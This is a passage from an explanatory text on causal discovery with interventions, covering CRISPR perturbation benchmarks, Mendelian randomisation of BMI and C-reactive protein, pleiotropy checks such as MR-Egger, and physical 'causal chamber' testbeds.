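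Sprengel and Velten then applied the methods to data from melanoma cells in which Cas9 had disrupted 221 genes, with an average of 160 cells per gene. The methods predicted different networks. Even for 40 genes chosen for their good data, any two methods had at most 28% of their combined arrows in common, and the two that overlapped most were variants of the same method. With all 221 genes, the greatest overlap was 4.8%. GIES and GRNBoost2 both identified some genes as causes of the gene STAT1 that STAT1 is known to regulate.

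Some researchers try to fill gaps in the data with computer predictions. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports that adding predicted results for genes nobody had silenced lowered the false omission rate of inferred networks. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, tested four other models and found that their predictions exaggerated effects and made the recovered networks worse. Unlike a new experiment, a predicted intervention can only reflect what the model learned from earlier data, including any mistakes about direction.

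### Side effects and weak interventions in gene experiments

A guide may also silence a gene other than its target. If the guide for A lowers B too, B will change whether or not A affects it, as sleep did when the gym passes came with a mattress voucher. CRISPR interference can also silence a neighbouring gene whose starting region overlaps the target's. Researchers often check for this by using several guides for the same gene, since different guides are unlikely to share unintended targets. Han and colleagues assume that such effects are minimal in their data, while Yang and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

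Weak interventions also make effects harder to detect. CausalBench keeps an intervention only if it lowered its target's expression by at least 30% (where this was measured), significantly changed at least 50 genes, and left at least 25 usable cells. If B responds in proportion to A, a 30% reduction changes B a third as much as a 90% reduction, and detecting the change takes roughly nine times as many cells.

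These rules also make the benchmark easier than a typical experiment, because they remove interventions with few visible effects. A method's accuracy on the remaining genes may not apply to genes with weaker effects.

CausalBench also discards individual cells if the silenced gene's expression is still above the lowest tenth of baseline values. Selecting cells after the intervention can create a difference that looks like a causal effect. Suppose the growth cycle affects both the silenced gene, A, and another gene, B, but A does not affect B. Cells at a stage with naturally low A are more likely to pass the filter, and these cells also have unusual levels of B. The remaining cells will then differ from the baseline in B, even though silencing A did not cause the difference. The risk is greatest when the guides are weak, because the filter then removes more cells.

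### Inherited variants as natural soft interventions

Mendelian randomisation uses inherited genetic differences to study cause and effect, since researchers cannot silence genes in healthy people to see what happens. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene more or less at random, so a variant that slightly raises body weight is assigned much as a treatment is in a randomised trial. The variant is a soft intervention on weight because diet, exercise and illness still affect it.

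The variant corresponds to F, the switch in the earlier graphs. It must affect the first trait, share no cause with the second, and affect the second only through the first. Variants are inherited at random only within families, so comparing unrelated people can still mislead if a variant is more common in a group that also differs in diet or income.

#### Body mass index and C-reactive protein

The level of C-reactive protein (CRP) in the blood rises with inflammation, and people with a higher body mass index (BMI) tend to have more of it. Body fat might cause inflammation, inflammation might cause weight gain, or something like smoking or illness might affect both.

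*C-reactive protein levels and body mass index* (Timpson, Nordestgaard and colleagues, 2011) tested both causal directions between C-reactive protein (CRP) and BMI in a large study of people in Copenhagen. The study used a variant of the gene FTO that raises BMI and a variant of the gene that encodes CRP.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference in BMI per doubling of CRP | 1.03 kg/m² | 1.00 to 1.07 |
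| Effect on BMI of doubling CRP, from the CRP variant | −0.24 kg/m² | −0.58 to 0.11 |
| Effect on CRP of raising BMI by one standard deviation, from the FTO variant | 41% higher | 10% to 80% higher |

People with the variant that raises CRP were not heavier, while people with the variant that raises BMI had more CRP. We would expect this pattern if BMI affects CRP and not the other way round.

The lack of an effect of CRP on BMI is informative because the estimate is fairly precise. The top of its interval, 0.11, is only about a tenth of the observed difference. An interval from −2 to 2 would have provided almost no evidence either way. The estimate for the effect of BMI on CRP is less precise, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 41%.

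The variants also cause small, lifelong shifts in each trait, so the results don't show how much CRP would fall if an adult lost weight over a few months.

#### Variants that affect both traits

If the FTO variant affected inflammation in some way that did not involve body weight, CRP would differ between the groups even if BMI had no effect on it. Geneticists call this pleiotropy. A guide with an unintended target creates the same problem. A study with only one variant for each trait has no good way to detect pleiotropy from the data.

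With several variants, we can compare the estimates from each. Suppose raising BMI by one unit raises some outcome by 0.5, and three variants raise BMI by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 units. If the variants affect the outcome only through BMI, they raise it by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and dividing by the change in BMI gives 0.5 each time. If each variant also raises the outcome by 0.02 in some other way, the ratios become 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55, and we can detect the side effect because the ratios differ.

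MR-Egger, a method that Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess introduced in 2015, fits a line through the variants' effects on the outcome, plotted against their effects on BMI. In this example, the line has the correct slope of 0.5 and meets the vertical axis at 0.02, the size of the side effect. But the method assumes that side effects are unrelated to how strongly each variant affects BMI. If they were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 instead, the line would pass through the origin with a slope of 0.7, and neither the line nor the ratios would reveal the error.

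Another check is to take a weighted median of the ratios. With enough data, this gives the right answer if variants without side effects carry more than half the weight. Since each method relies on a different assumption, researchers usually run several and compare the results.

#### Choosing the wrong trait as the target

In a two-way study, researchers also have to assign each variant to the trait it affects directly. Suppose a variant raises BMI by 0.10 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of BMI raises CRP by 0.4. The variant then raises CRP by 0.04, and a large enough survey would link it to CRP. Someone who used it as an instrument for CRP would divide 0.10 by 0.04 and conclude that CRP has a huge effect on BMI. Timpson and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a variant in the CRP gene itself.

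For variants with less obvious functions, Hemani, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) proposed checking which trait correlates more strongly with the variant. An effect usually weakens along a causal chain, so the variant in the example correlates more strongly with BMI (0.10) than with CRP (0.04). Measurement error can reverse this order. If recorded BMI had a correlation of only 0.3 with true BMI, the variant's correlation with recorded BMI would fall to 0.03, and CRP would wrongly appear to be the trait the variant affects first.

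### Physical devices with known causes

With genes and patients, researchers rarely know the true causal graph. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two devices with known causal graphs, described in *Causal chambers as a real-world physical testbed for AI methodology* (2025). One is a wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors. The other is a tunnel with a light source, rotating polarising filters and light sensors. A computer controls the settings and records the measurements, so it can carry out thousands of interventions with little effort. The team derived the causal graphs from the physics and design of the devices and checked them with experiments.

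The brightness of the light source (X) is known to affect the reading of a sensor (Y). If the computer makes the source brighter on average, the readings rise, but the distribution of readings at any given brightness stays the same. The computer can also change the sensor's exposure time, which is a soft intervention on the reading because brighter light still produces a higher one. This changes P(Y|X) but not P(X). Both results correctly point to X→Y.

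The filters provide a harder test for methods that use only observational data. When light passes through two polarising filters, the share of it that gets through the second is

cos² θ

where θ is the angle between them. The share is 1 at 0° and 0.25 at both −60° and 60°. If the angles are spread evenly around zero, they have no correlation with the sensor reading, although they strongly affect it. An algorithm that looks only for linear relationships will miss the arrow. One that assumes a nonlinear function plus independent noise could find its direction, because two different angles give the same reading. With interventions, a researcher can simply set the angle to 0° and then to 60° and compare the readings.

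The chambers also let researchers break one assumption at a time. For example, two sensors lit by the same source have correlated readings, and removing the source's brightness from the data makes it a hidden confounder. Changing one sensor's exposure time would then change its own reading but not the other's, which shows that the first reading does not affect the second. Researchers can also hide which setting the computer changed and test whether a method identifies it.

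Success in a chamber is easier to interpret than success on CausalBench because researchers can check every causal arrow. But the devices have far fewer variables than a cell, their sensors are much less noisy than RNA measurements, and the computer's interventions usually change only the intended variable. A method may therefore succeed in a chamber and still fail on genes. If it fails even in a chamber, it probably has a basic weakness.
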